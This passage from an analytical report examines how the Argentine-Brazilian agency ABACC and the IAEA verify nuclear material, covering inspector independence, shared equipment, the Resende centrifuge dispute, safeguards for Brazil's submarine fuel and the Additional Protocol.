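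A second reply is that too many people would have to keep the secret. A plot to hide missing uranium might have to include the operator, the inspectors, a foreign laboratory and several people in the Secretariat. ABACC's unannounced inspections and exchange of samples make this harder. But secrets involving many people do sometimes last. Argentina and Brazil had both hidden whole enrichment plants for years, although their nuclear scientists knew each other well.

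Small favours are probably a greater danger than a conspiracy. The specialist who inspects a fuel plant in Brazil this year may work at an Argentine fuel plant that Brazilians will inspect next year. If he is strict about a late report or a badly calibrated scale, he can expect the same treatment at home. His experience helps him spot an extra pipe, but it may also make him sympathetic to an operator with an awkward form to fill in. Nothing suggests that this has led anyone to overlook missing material, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

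ABACC cannot fully answer this objection by itself. Argentina and Brazil can learn a lot about each other from ABACC, but a third country cannot know from ABACC's reports alone that the two have not made a deal. For that it has to rely on the IAEA's independent measurements.

### Could the accused country block a finding?

Two of the Commission's four members come from the country under suspicion, and its rules of procedure require unanimous decisions. A country that had diverted uranium could therefore prevent the Commission from formally saying so.

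It is also likely to have an interested party on the Commission. In 1996 Brazil's members were the president of CNEN and a foreign ministry official. CNEN did nuclear work that ABACC had to inspect, so its president could have had to judge his own organisation. Argentina's nuclear member already came from a separate regulator. Brazil has since set up a separate National Nuclear Safety Authority, which ABACC lists among the participants at a meeting with the IAEA in November 2026.

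But the veto cannot stop the other government from finding out. If uranium goes missing in Brazil, the inspectors who discover it are Argentine. Half of the Secretariat's professional staff are also Argentine, and two Argentines on the Commission receive the report before anyone votes. Argentina could then press Brazil directly or use its rights under the treaty, and Marzo and colleagues mention no Commission vote as a condition for doing so.

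Marzo gave one example of how the system deals with a refusal, without naming the country or the plant. An operator refused to give ABACC's inspectors some information, so they could not reach a conclusion. The evaluation officers told the Secretary, who faxed all four members of the Commission. The member from that country's foreign ministry told the foreign minister, who told the president. The president ordered the people responsible to cooperate, and within a week ABACC had the information and could carry out its inspection. Marzo pointed out that the IAEA would have had to take a problem like this to its Board, which might not meet for three months.

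The episode shows that a small agency can reach a president quickly, in this case within a week. But this president wanted ABACC to succeed, and the obstacle was a stubborn operator, so we can't tell what would have happened if a president had ordered the refusal.

The veto probably matters most in doubtful cases. A country that blames a 2-kilogram gap on measurement error could stick to that explanation indefinitely. ABACC could ask for more records, measure the material again or hold a special inspection, but the Commission could not formally reject the explanation if that country objected. The other government would then have to choose between accepting the doubt and putting the treaty at risk over material that might not be missing.

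### Can borrowed inspectors be independent?

ABACC borrows its inspectors, so their regular employers could punish an inspector whose report caused trouble, or reward one who brought back useful information about a competitor.

The rules are meant to prevent this. During a mission, an inspector answers only to the Secretariat, may not take instructions from anyone else and must keep what he learns confidential. Inspectors also have legal immunity while they work for ABACC. Marzo added that they received generous daily allowances, and that ABACC's permanent officers earned about twice the normal salary for similar work in their countries, which he thought helped keep them independent.

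The rule that inspectors work only in the other country probably does more than any of this to keep them independent. An Argentine power company has little reason to protect a Brazilian reactor, so its employee can report a problem there without embarrassing his own boss. If ABACC let Brazilians inspect Brazilian plants, no allowance would be large enough to offset the conflict of interest.

Asked in 1996 whether either government had put pressure on ABACC, Marzo said he had never felt any, but this is weak evidence because he was describing his own employer to foreign officials. He also said inspectors were proud because they were "representing their country", which is hard to reconcile with the rule that they must not take instructions from it. In practice, ABACC seems to depend on both patriotism, which gives inspectors a reason to examine the other country's plants closely, and the rules,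 which are supposed to stop them from using the visits for anything else.

### What happens after a breach

If one country seriously breaches the Bilateral Agreement, the other may end it or suspend all or part of it. The country that does so must then notify the Secretaries-General of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

This remedy is strange because a country that used it after catching its neighbour cheating would lose its own inspectors' access. But that country would also be free of its promises under the agreement and might start a weapons programme of its own, and the notification would make the matter public. Both threats are probably more useful for deterring a breach than for responding to one.

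ABACC appears never to have publicly found non-compliance. ABACC (2017) reported no sign of diversion in 2015, and the Secretariat concluded that both countries had kept to the agreement in 2021 and again in 2024. The most likely explanation is that neither country has diverted anything, since neither seems to have wanted a bomb badly enough to take the risk.

The published reports are not strong evidence of this, though. They would look much the same if ABACC had found a dozen anomalies and settled them privately, which is what the agency was set up to do. The public knows about the operator who refused to cooperate only because Marzo told the story in his talks. The 2024 report gives the number of seals, samples and training courses, but not the number of discrepancies. ABACC could publish how many discrepancies it found each year and how long each took to resolve, without naming the plants.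 This would give outsiders a much better idea of how well the inspections work.

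## Whether the IAEA and other states accepted the findings

Governments that doubted ABACC's reports gained a second source of evidence in 1994, when the Quadripartite Agreement took effect and the IAEA began inspecting the same plants. The IAEA's job was awkward because it had to check ABACC's work and use as much of it as it could, but also be able to vouch for the result independently.

### What the agreement requires

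The agreement is in most respects a standard full-scope one (text in Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). Argentina and Brazil have the same duties, and a protocol sets out how the two inspectorates should work together.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all nuclear activities; describe the design of each plant; help IAEA inspectors do their work |
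| ABACC | Collect the plants' reports and keep central accounts; send the IAEA its accounting reports and a report of every ABACC inspection; report any serious loss without delay |
| IAEA | Check the findings of the Common System with its own measurements; make full use of the Common System; tell ABACC its results and conclusions |

Argentina and Brazil send most of their information for the IAEA through ABACC, from plant designs to objections to particular IAEA inspectors. According to Marzo (2004), in *Regional Arrangements*, each country has 20 days after the end of the month to report that month's inventory changes to ABACC, which must forward them to the IAEA by the thirtieth day. That leaves ABACC about ten days to check for errors. In 1994 it needed about eight working days, nearly all the time available. By 1997 the national authorities were sending reports on diskette, and ABACC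 needed two working days.

IAEA inspectors can examine the plants' records, measure any of the material, use their own instruments and obtain duplicate samples. ABACC's findings do not limit these rights. If the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, the Board can report this to the United Nations Security Council after giving the country a reasonable chance to reassure the Board.

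This largely solves the problem of the veto on ABACC's Commission. An accused country can stop the Commission from making a formal finding, but it has at most one of the 35 votes on the IAEA's Board. It also can't take the Board's finding to arbitration, although it can do so with most other disputes under the agreement.

### Two rules that conflict

The protocol requires ABACC and the IAEA to reach independent conclusions and to avoid unnecessary duplication. In his 1996 talk, which ISIS transcribed, Marzo said these two rules conflict and that this was "always very difficult in day-by-day life".

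Suppose an ABACC inspector weighs a drum of uranium in the morning and an IAEA inspector arrives in the afternoon. The IAEA inspector can weigh the drum again, which duplicates the work, or copy down ABACC's figure, which makes the IAEA's conclusion depend on ABACC's honesty and the accuracy of its scales.

The agreement includes a way to reduce repetition, though it does not define how much is necessary. It caps the IAEA's routine inspections. At a reactor, for example, the limit is a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days. How much of that limit the IAEA uses depends partly on how well ABACC performs. The IAEA has to consider whether ABACC's reports arrive promptly and match the IAEA's measurements, how much material is unaccounted for, and whether ABACC's safeguards are independent of the plants' operators. The parties then agree on an estimate of inspection days for each plant, which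 applies only while ABACC keeps up its own inspections and reports.

ABACC can therefore earn lighter checks by doing good work, which seems a sensible compromise. But the IAEA judges the quality of that work, and it has reason to be strict because missing a diversion would damage its reputation. A Liaison Committee of all four parties meets at least once a year to review these arrangements. It can propose changes to the number of inspection days but cannot impose them.

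### What the new rules cost operators

When the experts rewrote the Common System to fit INFCIRC/153, the model for full-scope safeguards agreements, operators did most of the extra work. The Quadripartite Agreement shows what that work involved.

The new accounting rules divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, and operators measure whatever enters or leaves each area. For every batch of material, they record what it is, how much there is and where it came from or went, with separate figures for uranium, thorium and plutonium. They also keep calibration data for tanks and instruments, estimate measurement errors and explain any accidental loss. They must keep all these records for at least five years.

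In 2003 the two countries submitted 464 reports, containing 2,572 lines of inventory changes and 3,715 lines of inventory. A computer could process that easily, but ABACC received its reports on paper until the end of 1996.

Operators also had to receive the inspectors. *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, by Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues, gives two examples from the mid-1990s. An Argentine fuel plant normally had four ABACC inspections a year, totalling 21 inspector-days. Brazil's small centrifuge plant had nine, including three unannounced, totalling about 30 inspector-days. These figures exclude the IAEA's inspectors, who came as well.

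The Quadripartite Agreement suspended IAEA inspections under some of the older agreements covering plants with foreign equipment, and provided for talks with supplier countries about suspending the rest. But Argentina and Brazil still may not use items listed under those agreements for any military purpose.

### One more level than Euratom

Euratom had worked alongside the IAEA for years, so it was the obvious model for ABACC's relationship with the agency. But ABACC's system has an extra level. The table follows Marzo's description of both systems.

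| Level | Argentina and Brazil | Euratom countries |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Operator reports to the national authority | Operator reports to Euratom |
| Country | National authority reports to ABACC | None |
| Region | ABACC reports to the IAEA | Euratom reports to the IAEA |
| World | IAEA | IAEA |

Adding ABACC as an extra level means that more people have to agree. The IAEA normally negotiates a "facility attachment" for each plant, which sets out how it will inspect there. ABACC needs its own manual for the same plant, which also has to cover the national authority's dealings with the operator and with ABACC. The parties had hoped to bring all the detailed arrangements into force within 180 days. At the end of 2003, almost ten years after the agreement took effect, 49 facility attachments were in force and 12 were still under negotiation. Some of the 12 may have been for newer plants,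 but in 1996 the parties were still negotiating ten.

ABACC can be very small because the national authorities supply its inspectors and laboratories. In the 1990s it needed only ten permanent technical staff. Keeping the national authorities also meant that neither government had to hand over its nuclear accounts to a foreign body, which both would probably have refused to do in 1991.

The protocol requires the IAEA to treat ABACC at least as well as any regional system that is similarly independent and effective. In practice, the comparison was with Euratom, which had agreed with the IAEA in 1992 to share equipment and avoid sending two inspectors to do one job. ABACC therefore had a good argument for the same treatment, but it first had to convince the IAEA that it was as independent and effective as Euratom.

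### The IAEA's early doubts

In an interview quoted in the *Verification cotton* study, Marzo recalled that IAEA inspectors at first doubted that ABACC could carry out technical verification at all, and that it took three years to persuade them. This fits the timeline in *Nuclear Verification in Argentina and Brazil* (Feu Alvim, Mafra and Raffo, 1997). The IAEA and ABACC began using their first guidelines for coordinating inspections in January 1997, almost three years after the Quadripartite Agreement took effect.

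In 1996, while the argument was still going on, Marzo said that five or six inspectors sometimes turned up at a tiny laboratory that held only a few kilograms of nuclear material, perhaps natural uranium. ABACC and the IAEA each put their own seals on the same items. IAEA inspectors brought their own multichannel analysers, which help to identify nuclear material from its radiation, from Vienna. They refused to use ABACC's analysers because they wanted to be independent, but borrowed them when their own broke.

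The figures for that year suggest he was not exaggerating much. ABACC's inspectors had a right to accompany the IAEA's, and they did so on 23 of ABACC's 160 inspections in 1996, or about one in seven.

Marzo blamed the IAEA's attitude partly on 25 difficult years with Euratom. That may be true, but the IAEA also had better reasons to be careful. ABACC was new, it belonged to the two countries it inspected, and both had recently kept enrichment plants secret. In 1994, an inspector would have had little evidence that ABACC's instruments were accurate.

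South Africa gave the IAEA another reason. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors began to check the declaration. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors can correctly count everything a country declares and still not know whether it left anything out or what it did before the declaration.

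The IAEA measured what Argentina and Brazil had declared, and also checked that the declarations were complete. To do this, it sent two delegations to both countries within six months. They visited all kinds of nuclear plants and asked about enrichment levels and the production of yellowcake, the concentrated uranium that comes from processing ore. Figures like these should be consistent with each other. If a country has produced much more yellowcake than its declared plants can account for, its declaration is incomplete. The IAEA also asked to examine samples from its first inspections for traces of undeclared work.

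Marzo thought that the two countries had perhaps not answered every question, but that the IAEA was satisfied with the process. ABACC could not have settled any open questions by itself, because its first round of checks had covered only declared material. Having a second set of inspectors recount the same drums would not have settled them either.

### Sharing equipment but not conclusions

ABACC and the IAEA drafted their first guidelines in February 1995 and took nearly two years to agree on them. Marzo was unimpressed by the draft he saw in 1996, which he compared to "water with sugar". The draft covered only common seals that both agencies could read, so that each would not have to attach its own.

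This modest start led to much more sharing. The two agencies had agreed on 19 procedures for using equipment jointly by the time of Marzo's 2004 paper, and on about 40 by 2021, according to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021). The agencies now plan purchases together. Before an inspection, their inspectors meet at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro to divide the tasks and plan the logistics, and afterwards each team writes its own report. The agencies also have joint arrangements for unannounced inspections at enrichment plants.

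ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) records that, ten years into the sharing, the agencies approved common use of cameras at two power stations, seals at two sites, and neutron collars, which check nuclear fuel, at a fuel plant in each country. In January and February they also tested SJAR, a computer program for auditing plants' records. ABACC then trained people to use it, and both agencies approved it for routine use in September. Their inspectors could now audit a plant's records by the same method, which made it easier to tell whether a disagreement came from the records or from how someone had read them.

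Sharing a camera makes it harder for ABACC and the IAEA to stay independent. *Safeguards in Latin American Countries* (Peixoto, 2008) gives data authentication as the solution. If a camera marks its pictures in a way nobody can forge, each agency can confirm that the pictures are genuine and judge for itself what they show. This protects against someone altering the pictures later, but a scene staged in front of the camera would still fool both agencies, so the IAEA needs some measurements of its own.

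The agencies handle samples in a similar way. Their inspectors choose items at random and take both agencies' samples from the same items at the same time. In 2004 the IAEA sent ABACC its results for samples that the two had collected between 2001 and 2003. ABACC compared them with its own laboratories' results and with international targets for accuracy. This is a good use of duplication, because the comparison could have revealed a laboratory that consistently read too high or too low.

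ABACC has also contributed a technique for sampling uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas that inspectors at enrichment plants usually collect in a steel tube. In the ABACC-Cristallini method, the gas enters a plastic tube containing pellets of alumina, an aluminium oxide, and reacts to form a solid. *Qualification for Safeguards Purposes of UF6 Sampling Using Alumina* (2017) reports that the solid is cheaper and relatively safer to transport, that the laboratory does not need liquid nitrogen to handle it, and that the pellets turn from white to yellow, so the inspector can see the sampling happen. In its tests, ABACC sampled each of four reference materials of known composition by two methods.

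*Validation of the Cristallini Sampling Method for UF6* (Amaraggi, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how scientists from the IAEA and the European Commission ran their own validation of the method. ASTM's industrial standard, *Standard Practice for Sampling Gaseous Uranium Hexafluoride using Alumina Pellets* (2026), is also based on it. It was a real change for IAEA scientists to test an ABACC invention, because in the mid-1990s IAEA inspectors had used ABACC's analysers only when their own broke.

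### How much work the agencies saved

The table shows ABACC's inspections before and after the guidelines came into use in January 1997.

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 160 | 133 | 111 | 115 | 105 | 108 | 103 |
| Person-days in the plants | 627 | 449 | 369 | 379 | 373 | 400 | 401 |

ABACC spent 41% fewer days in the plants in 2000 than in 1996. Much of the fall probably had a cause other than better coordination. In 1996 ABACC attended eight transfers of spent fuel in Argentina, each lasting 21 days. If one inspector was present every day, the transfers took 168 days and all other work took about 459. ABACC's totals from 2000 to 2004 were 13 to 20% below those 459 days.

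So coordination may have cut ABACC's fieldwork by up to a fifth, if nothing else made inspections quicker. If the later totals also include fuel transfers, the reduction was larger. The visits on which ABACC accompanied the IAEA no longer appear separately after 1999, probably because the agencies had merged them with ordinary joint inspections.

ABACC also became more efficient over the longer term. Over its first 30 years, the two countries' uranium stock tripled and their plutonium stock grew fivefold, while ABACC kept the same number of officers. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because much of the plutonium is in spent fuel, which needs little attention once it is stored under seals and cameras.

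It is less clear that the arrangement saves money. ABACC's budget of about $3 million paid for 103 inspections in 2004, or about $29,000 each. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2004* (2005) gives safeguards costs of about $120 million and 2,302 inspections worldwide, or about $52,000 each. But ABACC's figure leaves out its inspectors' salaries and its equipment, and the IAEA's inspectors travel much further. In any case, ABACC's costs come on top of the IAEA's, because the IAEA also inspects both countries.

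### Whether outsiders trusted ABACC or the IAEA

ABACC's supporters believe it provides a kind of assurance that the IAEA could not provide alone. This view has some merit, because ABACC's plant specialists may notice things that an IAEA inspector would miss. Feu Alvim and his co-authors, all from ABACC, wrote of "neighbors watching neighbors" and wanted the IAEA to concentrate more and more on checking the quality of regional systems. But the IAEA never went as far as they hoped, and it still takes its own measurements.

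Others think that foreign governments relaxed only once the IAEA was involved. The winter of 1993–94 is a rare test of this view, because ABACC had just finished its first round of checks and the Quadripartite Agreement was not yet in force. If ABACC's findings had been enough, suppliers should have begun to relax. Instead, Germany was reportedly still considering ending its nuclear cooperation with Brazil. Its new export law required full safeguards, so this does not show that Germany doubted ABACC's competence. But German lawmakers evidently did not consider a two-country inspectorate a good enough substitute for those safeguards.

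The IAEA also draws its published conclusions on its own authority. In its annual statement on the countries it inspects, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities for countries with full-scope safeguards but no Additional Protocol in force. Argentina and Brazil were still in this group in the statement for 2023. The IAEA gives many countries with an Additional Protocol a broader assurance that covers all nuclear material, but it has not given Argentina and Brazil that assurance, even with ABACC in place.

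ABACC's conclusions agree with the IAEA's. In 2004, for example, ABACC reported no sign that either country had diverted material to prohibited activities. This agreement is more convincing than one agency's conclusion alone, but less convincing than if the two agencies did not share cameras, seals and sampling methods.

The evidence therefore suggests that outsiders mainly trusted the IAEA. ABACC's most important contribution was probably to make the IAEA acceptable to Argentina and Brazil. Both had refused full-scope safeguards for decades, partly because they feared industrial espionage. *Verification cotton* traces its title to Bernadino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer who wanted a soft layer that would allow inspections of Brazil's programme despite such fears and a general distrust of international institutions. ABACC gave the two governments inspectors they already knew and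 their own representative in dealings with the IAEA. They might have accepted IAEA safeguards without ABACC, since suppliers were pressing them hard, but the decision would have been much harder to defend at home.

The two countries' next steps fit this explanation. The Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect for Argentina in January 1994 and for Brazil in May, after they and Chile had proposed amendments. One amendment left special inspections under the treaty to the IAEA alone, which shows that the two countries preferred the IAEA to a regional body that included their other neighbours. By 1996 both also belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of exporters that had once restricted their purchases. Their membership is perhaps the clearest sign that other governments had accepted them.

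Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil followed in 1998. Neither had to replace ABACC or admit new inspectors, because the IAEA accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as meeting the requirements of both treaties. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (1991) lists the exchanges of letters that confirmed this, with Argentina in 1997 and with Brazil in 1998 and 2000. Joining therefore required much less of them than it would have in 1990. But Argentina's foreign ministry expected membership to win foreign confidence and technology, so it evidently thought some governments still wanted more than ABACC and the IAEA together had given them.

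Joining the NPT also dealt with a weakness in the Quadripartite Agreement, which remains in force only while Argentina and Brazil are parties to the Bilateral Agreement. If a quarrel had ended the Bilateral Agreement before they joined, the IAEA's full-scope safeguards could have ended too. If that happened now, the NPT would still require both countries to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, although they might have to negotiate a new agreement to implement them.

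## Whether the arrangement holds when secrets are at stake

The NPT obliges Argentina and Brazil to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, but it does not settle how much an inspector may see. Brazil has argued with the IAEA about this for more than 20 years, each time because it wanted to hide something it was allowed to have. The disputes have been over the centrifuges in its enrichment plant at Resende, the fuel for its planned nuclear submarine, and the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that would widen the IAEA's access.

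Both sides can cite the Quadripartite Agreement. It entitles the IAEA to make its own measurements and observations, but Article 7, in the text that the Centre for International Law publishes, limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. Nobody defined that minimum, so the parties have to negotiate it plant by plant. Article 7 also lets a country show especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna.

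### The screens at Resende

The plant at Resende, about 90 miles west of Rio de Janeiro, enriches uranium for Brazil's power stations and, eventually, for export, according to Morrison, in *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*. IAEA inspectors who visited in early 2004, before the plant was finished, found parts of the site and equipment covered up. Brazilian officials admitted this and offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the surrounding area, but not look at the machines. The officials said their equipment was up to 30% more efficient than anything before it, and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it, the Arms Control Association reported. Brazil said the technology had taken 20 years and a billion dollars to develop.

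For uranium that is on the books, inspectors can manage without seeing the centrifuges. They can use a simple balance:

uranium-235 in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 71 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 1,108 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4% and leaves 8,892 kilograms of waste at 0.3%. The fuel contains about 44 kilograms of uranium-235 and the waste about 27, for a total of 71. If someone had taken 25 kilograms of uranium-235, one "significant quantity", more than a third of the total would be missing, which is too much for any plausible measurement error to explain.

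Undeclared uranium is harder to detect. To make one significant quantity of bomb-grade uranium from scratch, a plant needs about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and about 5,400 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If a plant declared a capacity of 20,000 units a year but its machines were 30% better than inspectors thought, it would have 6,000 units to spare, enough for about one bomb a year. Inspectors have a better chance of estimating a centrifuge's capacity if they can measure the machine.

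To use the spare capacity, though, the operator would have to pipe the secret uranium in and the product out. The operator could also enrich uranium far beyond fuel grade by reconnecting the pipes between centrifuges. An inspector who can follow the pipes and valves can check for both, and samples from the plant's surroundings may contain particles of uranium more enriched than the operator declared.

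The two sides eventually settled on roughly this arrangement. In April 2004, Brazil had limited inspectors to visiting the area around the plant and monitoring the uranium that entered and left. In September, it offered to show them the tubes leading to and from the centrifuges but hide the centrifuges behind panels about two metres high. When inspectors returned on 19 October, they saw pipes and valves, but other components stayed behind panels.

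A second team came on 16–18 November to verify the plant's design. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* quoted Brazil's science minister as saying that the IAEA had verified the design, but an IAEA spokeswoman said it was still assessing how to inspect the plant. Within days the IAEA accepted Brazil's restrictions, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004). The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) treats this as the end of the dispute. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006.

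Brazil got most of what it wanted, because the IAEA was allowed to see less of the centrifuges than it had asked to. But the IAEA did get to see the part that mattered most for tracking uranium, which Brazil had refused to show in April. The bargain was reasonable, though it left inspectors less sure of the plant's capacity, and they have to make up for that with measurements, samples and surprise visits.

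The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from than protecting trade secrets. In 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, who once worked for a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. Germany wanted to try him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cited evidence that he had helped Brazil too. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours of a German or Pakistani design, although a Brazilian minister called the technology "100 percent Brazilian".

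If the rumours were true, Brazil had an embarrassing secret, but safeguards are not meant to uncover secrets of that kind. The precedent is more worrying, because Iran was resisting inspectors at the same time, and a government with worse intentions than Brazil's could ask for the same panels.

ABACC's presence did not prevent a dispute between Brazil and the IAEA over the Resende plant. Argentine inspectors might have known all they needed to about the plant, but the IAEA had to be able to verify it independently.

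### Surprise visits to a naval base

Brazil's navy, which developed the centrifuges at Resende, also must admit ABACC and the IAEA to its own enrichment plant at Aramar. In a working paper for an NPT conference, Brazil (2022) described the navy's nuclear plants as the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards.

The two-hour limit on delaying surprise visits to the navy's plant balances secrecy against detection in much the same way as the panels at Resende. In two hours, operators can cover a machine or put away a drawing, but they probably can't empty the uranium gas from a set of linked centrifuges, remove an illicit pipe and make the plant look as declared. The limit works only if the inspectors already know what the pipework should look like, which is why design information verification matters so much at these plants.

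A newer building at Aramar is harder to deal with. It is a hangar where the navy is assembling a land-based prototype of its submarine reactor. The navy will first test the propulsion plant with steam from an ordinary boiler and only later load nuclear fuel, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. Inspectors can learn little from the empty hangar, but they can learn more as the navy fits it out. The three parties therefore worked out a special procedure for checking the design without exposing secrets, and tried it in September 2024, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Starting the checks early was sensible because a hidden room is easier to find before the walls are finished.

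### Fuel for a submarine

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets either country use safeguarded material for nuclear propulsion of a vehicle, "including submarines and prototypes", under special procedures. The country must tell the IAEA through ABACC and confirm that it will not use the material for explosives while those procedures apply. The country and the IAEA then make an arrangement setting out when the procedures start and stop and what the country must report. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material.

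The arrangement must not involve approval of the project or classified knowledge of it, so the IAEA cannot veto the submarine or demand the reactor's design. But the IAEA must still agree to the arrangement, which gives it some leverage.

Unlike the standard full-scope agreement, Article 13 keeps safeguards on the material while it is used for propulsion, though in a different form. Brazil and Australia are likely to be the first countries without nuclear weapons to operate nuclear-powered attack submarines. The table compares their plans, as described in *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton 2026).

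| | Australia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Article 14 of its standard agreement | Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement |
| During propulsion | Ordinary safeguards do not apply | Special procedures apply |
| Fuel | Highly enriched uranium from the United States and Britain, in welded units | Low-enriched uranium made in Brazil |
| Refuelling | Never | Several times |
| Additional Protocol | In force | Not in force |

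Australia will have the more dangerous fuel, but it will arrive in sealed units, and Australia plans neither to open them nor to enrich uranium. Brazil's fuel could not make a bomb without further enrichment, but Brazil has the plants to do that. Uranium counts as "low-enriched" if less than 20% of it is uranium-235. Enriching natural uranium to 20% means removing 965 of every 1,000 atoms, which leaves 35, including 7 of uranium-235. Reaching bomb grade means removing only 27 more.

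The submarine fuel is hard to verify mainly because inspectors can't use their usual tools. In the volume edited by Kwong and Dalton, James Casterton, a former chair of the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards, explains that details of the fuel, including how much uranium it contains, will be secret. No navy is likely to allow IAEA seals or cameras that transmit data on a submarine at sea. Inspectors may have to accept a nominal figure for the uranium and use an instrument to confirm that nuclear material is there. Casterton also wants them to have access to the submarine in port or dry dock, above all in Brazil's case, because its crews can take the fuel out.

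Uranium would be hard to steal from a submerged submarine. The risk is greater just before the fuel is loaded and just after it is unloaded, when it is on land and nobody outside the navy is allowed to see it properly. Much therefore depends on when the special procedures start and stop, and Casterton lists the starting point as an open question.

It is also unclear when the special procedures end. Under Brazil's 2022 paper, spent fuel would go into a storage pool, where it could stay for years, and return to ordinary safeguards only when it moves to dry storage. Yet Article 13 applies the special procedures only while the material "is used for nuclear propulsion", and fuel in a pool is no longer used for that. If the IAEA accepts Brazil's approach, it will lose a good chance to count the fuel. However, Brazil says it has no reprocessing plant and no plans to build one, which makes the plutonium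 in spent fuel less of a danger.

Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, is the most pessimistic, warning that submarine programmes will put thousands of kilograms of highly enriched and low-enriched uranium completely outside safeguards. That overstates the problem in Brazil, where Article 13 keeps some safeguards in place, but whether his warning proves wrong in practice depends on an arrangement that is still unfinished.

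### Talks since 2021

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to start discussions, and sent a proposal the following May. The IAEA presented its own ideas in November 2022 and held four more meetings with Brazil and ABACC between May 2023 and November 2024, mostly about the prototype. Brazil supplied updated designs in September 2024. By November 2025 the talks had sped up, according to *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu 2025).

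The talks were still going on in May 2026, when Brazil (2026) told the NPT's review conference that it was consulting ABACC and the IAEA regularly. By then the three had spent more than four years on one clause of an agreement whose text took about a year to negotiate. They have time, since Naval News' *Brazil's nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* gives 2034 as the earliest delivery date for the submarine. But Article 13 also covers prototypes, so the navy needs the arrangement before it fuels the prototype reactor at Aramar.

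ABACC's part in the final arrangement looks modest. Brazil says ABACC will keep records of the total quantity and composition of the fuel. The arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA, whose Director General will send it to the Board "for appropriate action", but it is unclear whether the Board will have to approve it. China wants IAEA members to help design the rules for such arrangements, at least for Australia's submarines. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna opposes any parallel process and wants to leave the technical work to the IAEA's staff. Australia has a stake in this because it will need an arrangement of its own.

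In September 2026 South Korea formally asked the IAEA for talks on its own planned submarines, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). South Korea's safeguards agreement has the standard clause, so the country could not simply copy Brazil's terms, but it could cite any concession made to Brazil on access or secrecy.

### What the Additional Protocol would add

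The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s because its inspectors had been good at checking declared material but poor at finding anything else. A country with a protocol in force has to declare activities that involve no safeguarded material, such as uranium mining, some research, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The IAEA can then ask to visit the sites of these activities, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

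The protocol would fill much of the gap left by the panels at Resende. A secret enrichment campaign needs tonnes of undeclared uranium, and the protocol would give the IAEA more information about mines. The campaign also needs centrifuges, and inspectors who know how many rotors a country has made can work out how many machines it should have. Brazil probably finds the protocol so hard to accept because its navy wants to protect the centrifuges and the submarine, and the protocol would allow visits to workshops that hold no uranium.

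Brazil also objects on political grounds. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out additions to the NPT's obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. In its May 2026 statement, Brazil called additional protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said that nobody could make them a condition for using rights under the treaty. This is legally correct, since the NPT requires only full-scope safeguards.

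Both countries have also long argued that ABACC already provides a second layer of inspection. Some defenders of ABACC go further and argue that the protocol would damage it. They believe the protocol turns inspectors into something like intelligence agents, who assume a country is lying, whereas ABACC works by building trust. They also fear that the IAEA would search for undeclared activities without ABACC, leaving it with little to do.

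The argument about trade secrets is weaker than it sounds, because the protocol lets a country restrict what inspectors see in order to protect sensitive technology. Brazil obtained similar restrictions at Resende without a protocol. The concern about ABACC's role is more reasonable, but Argentina and Brazil could address it by writing ABACC into the text, as they did in 1991.

The submarine may yet force Brazil to decide whether to accept an additional protocol. Diplomats in Vienna told Folha de São Paulo that the special procedures would almost certainly need one to win approval, according to The Rio Times. Casterton suggests as a compromise that Brazil voluntarily adopt some of the protocol's measures, such as giving more information and opening more naval sites. That would spare Brazil a public retreat. But Brazil could easily withdraw voluntary measures, and it would be most tempted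 to do so when other governments most wanted them.

In 2024, after the press reported that France would go on helping with Brazil's submarine, the IAEA asked France for any relevant information, citing France's protocol. France replied that its cooperation concerned conventional components and that it would keep reporting anything it was obliged to. The IAEA could not have made the same request on that legal basis to Brazil, which has no such protocol.

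### The suppliers' exception

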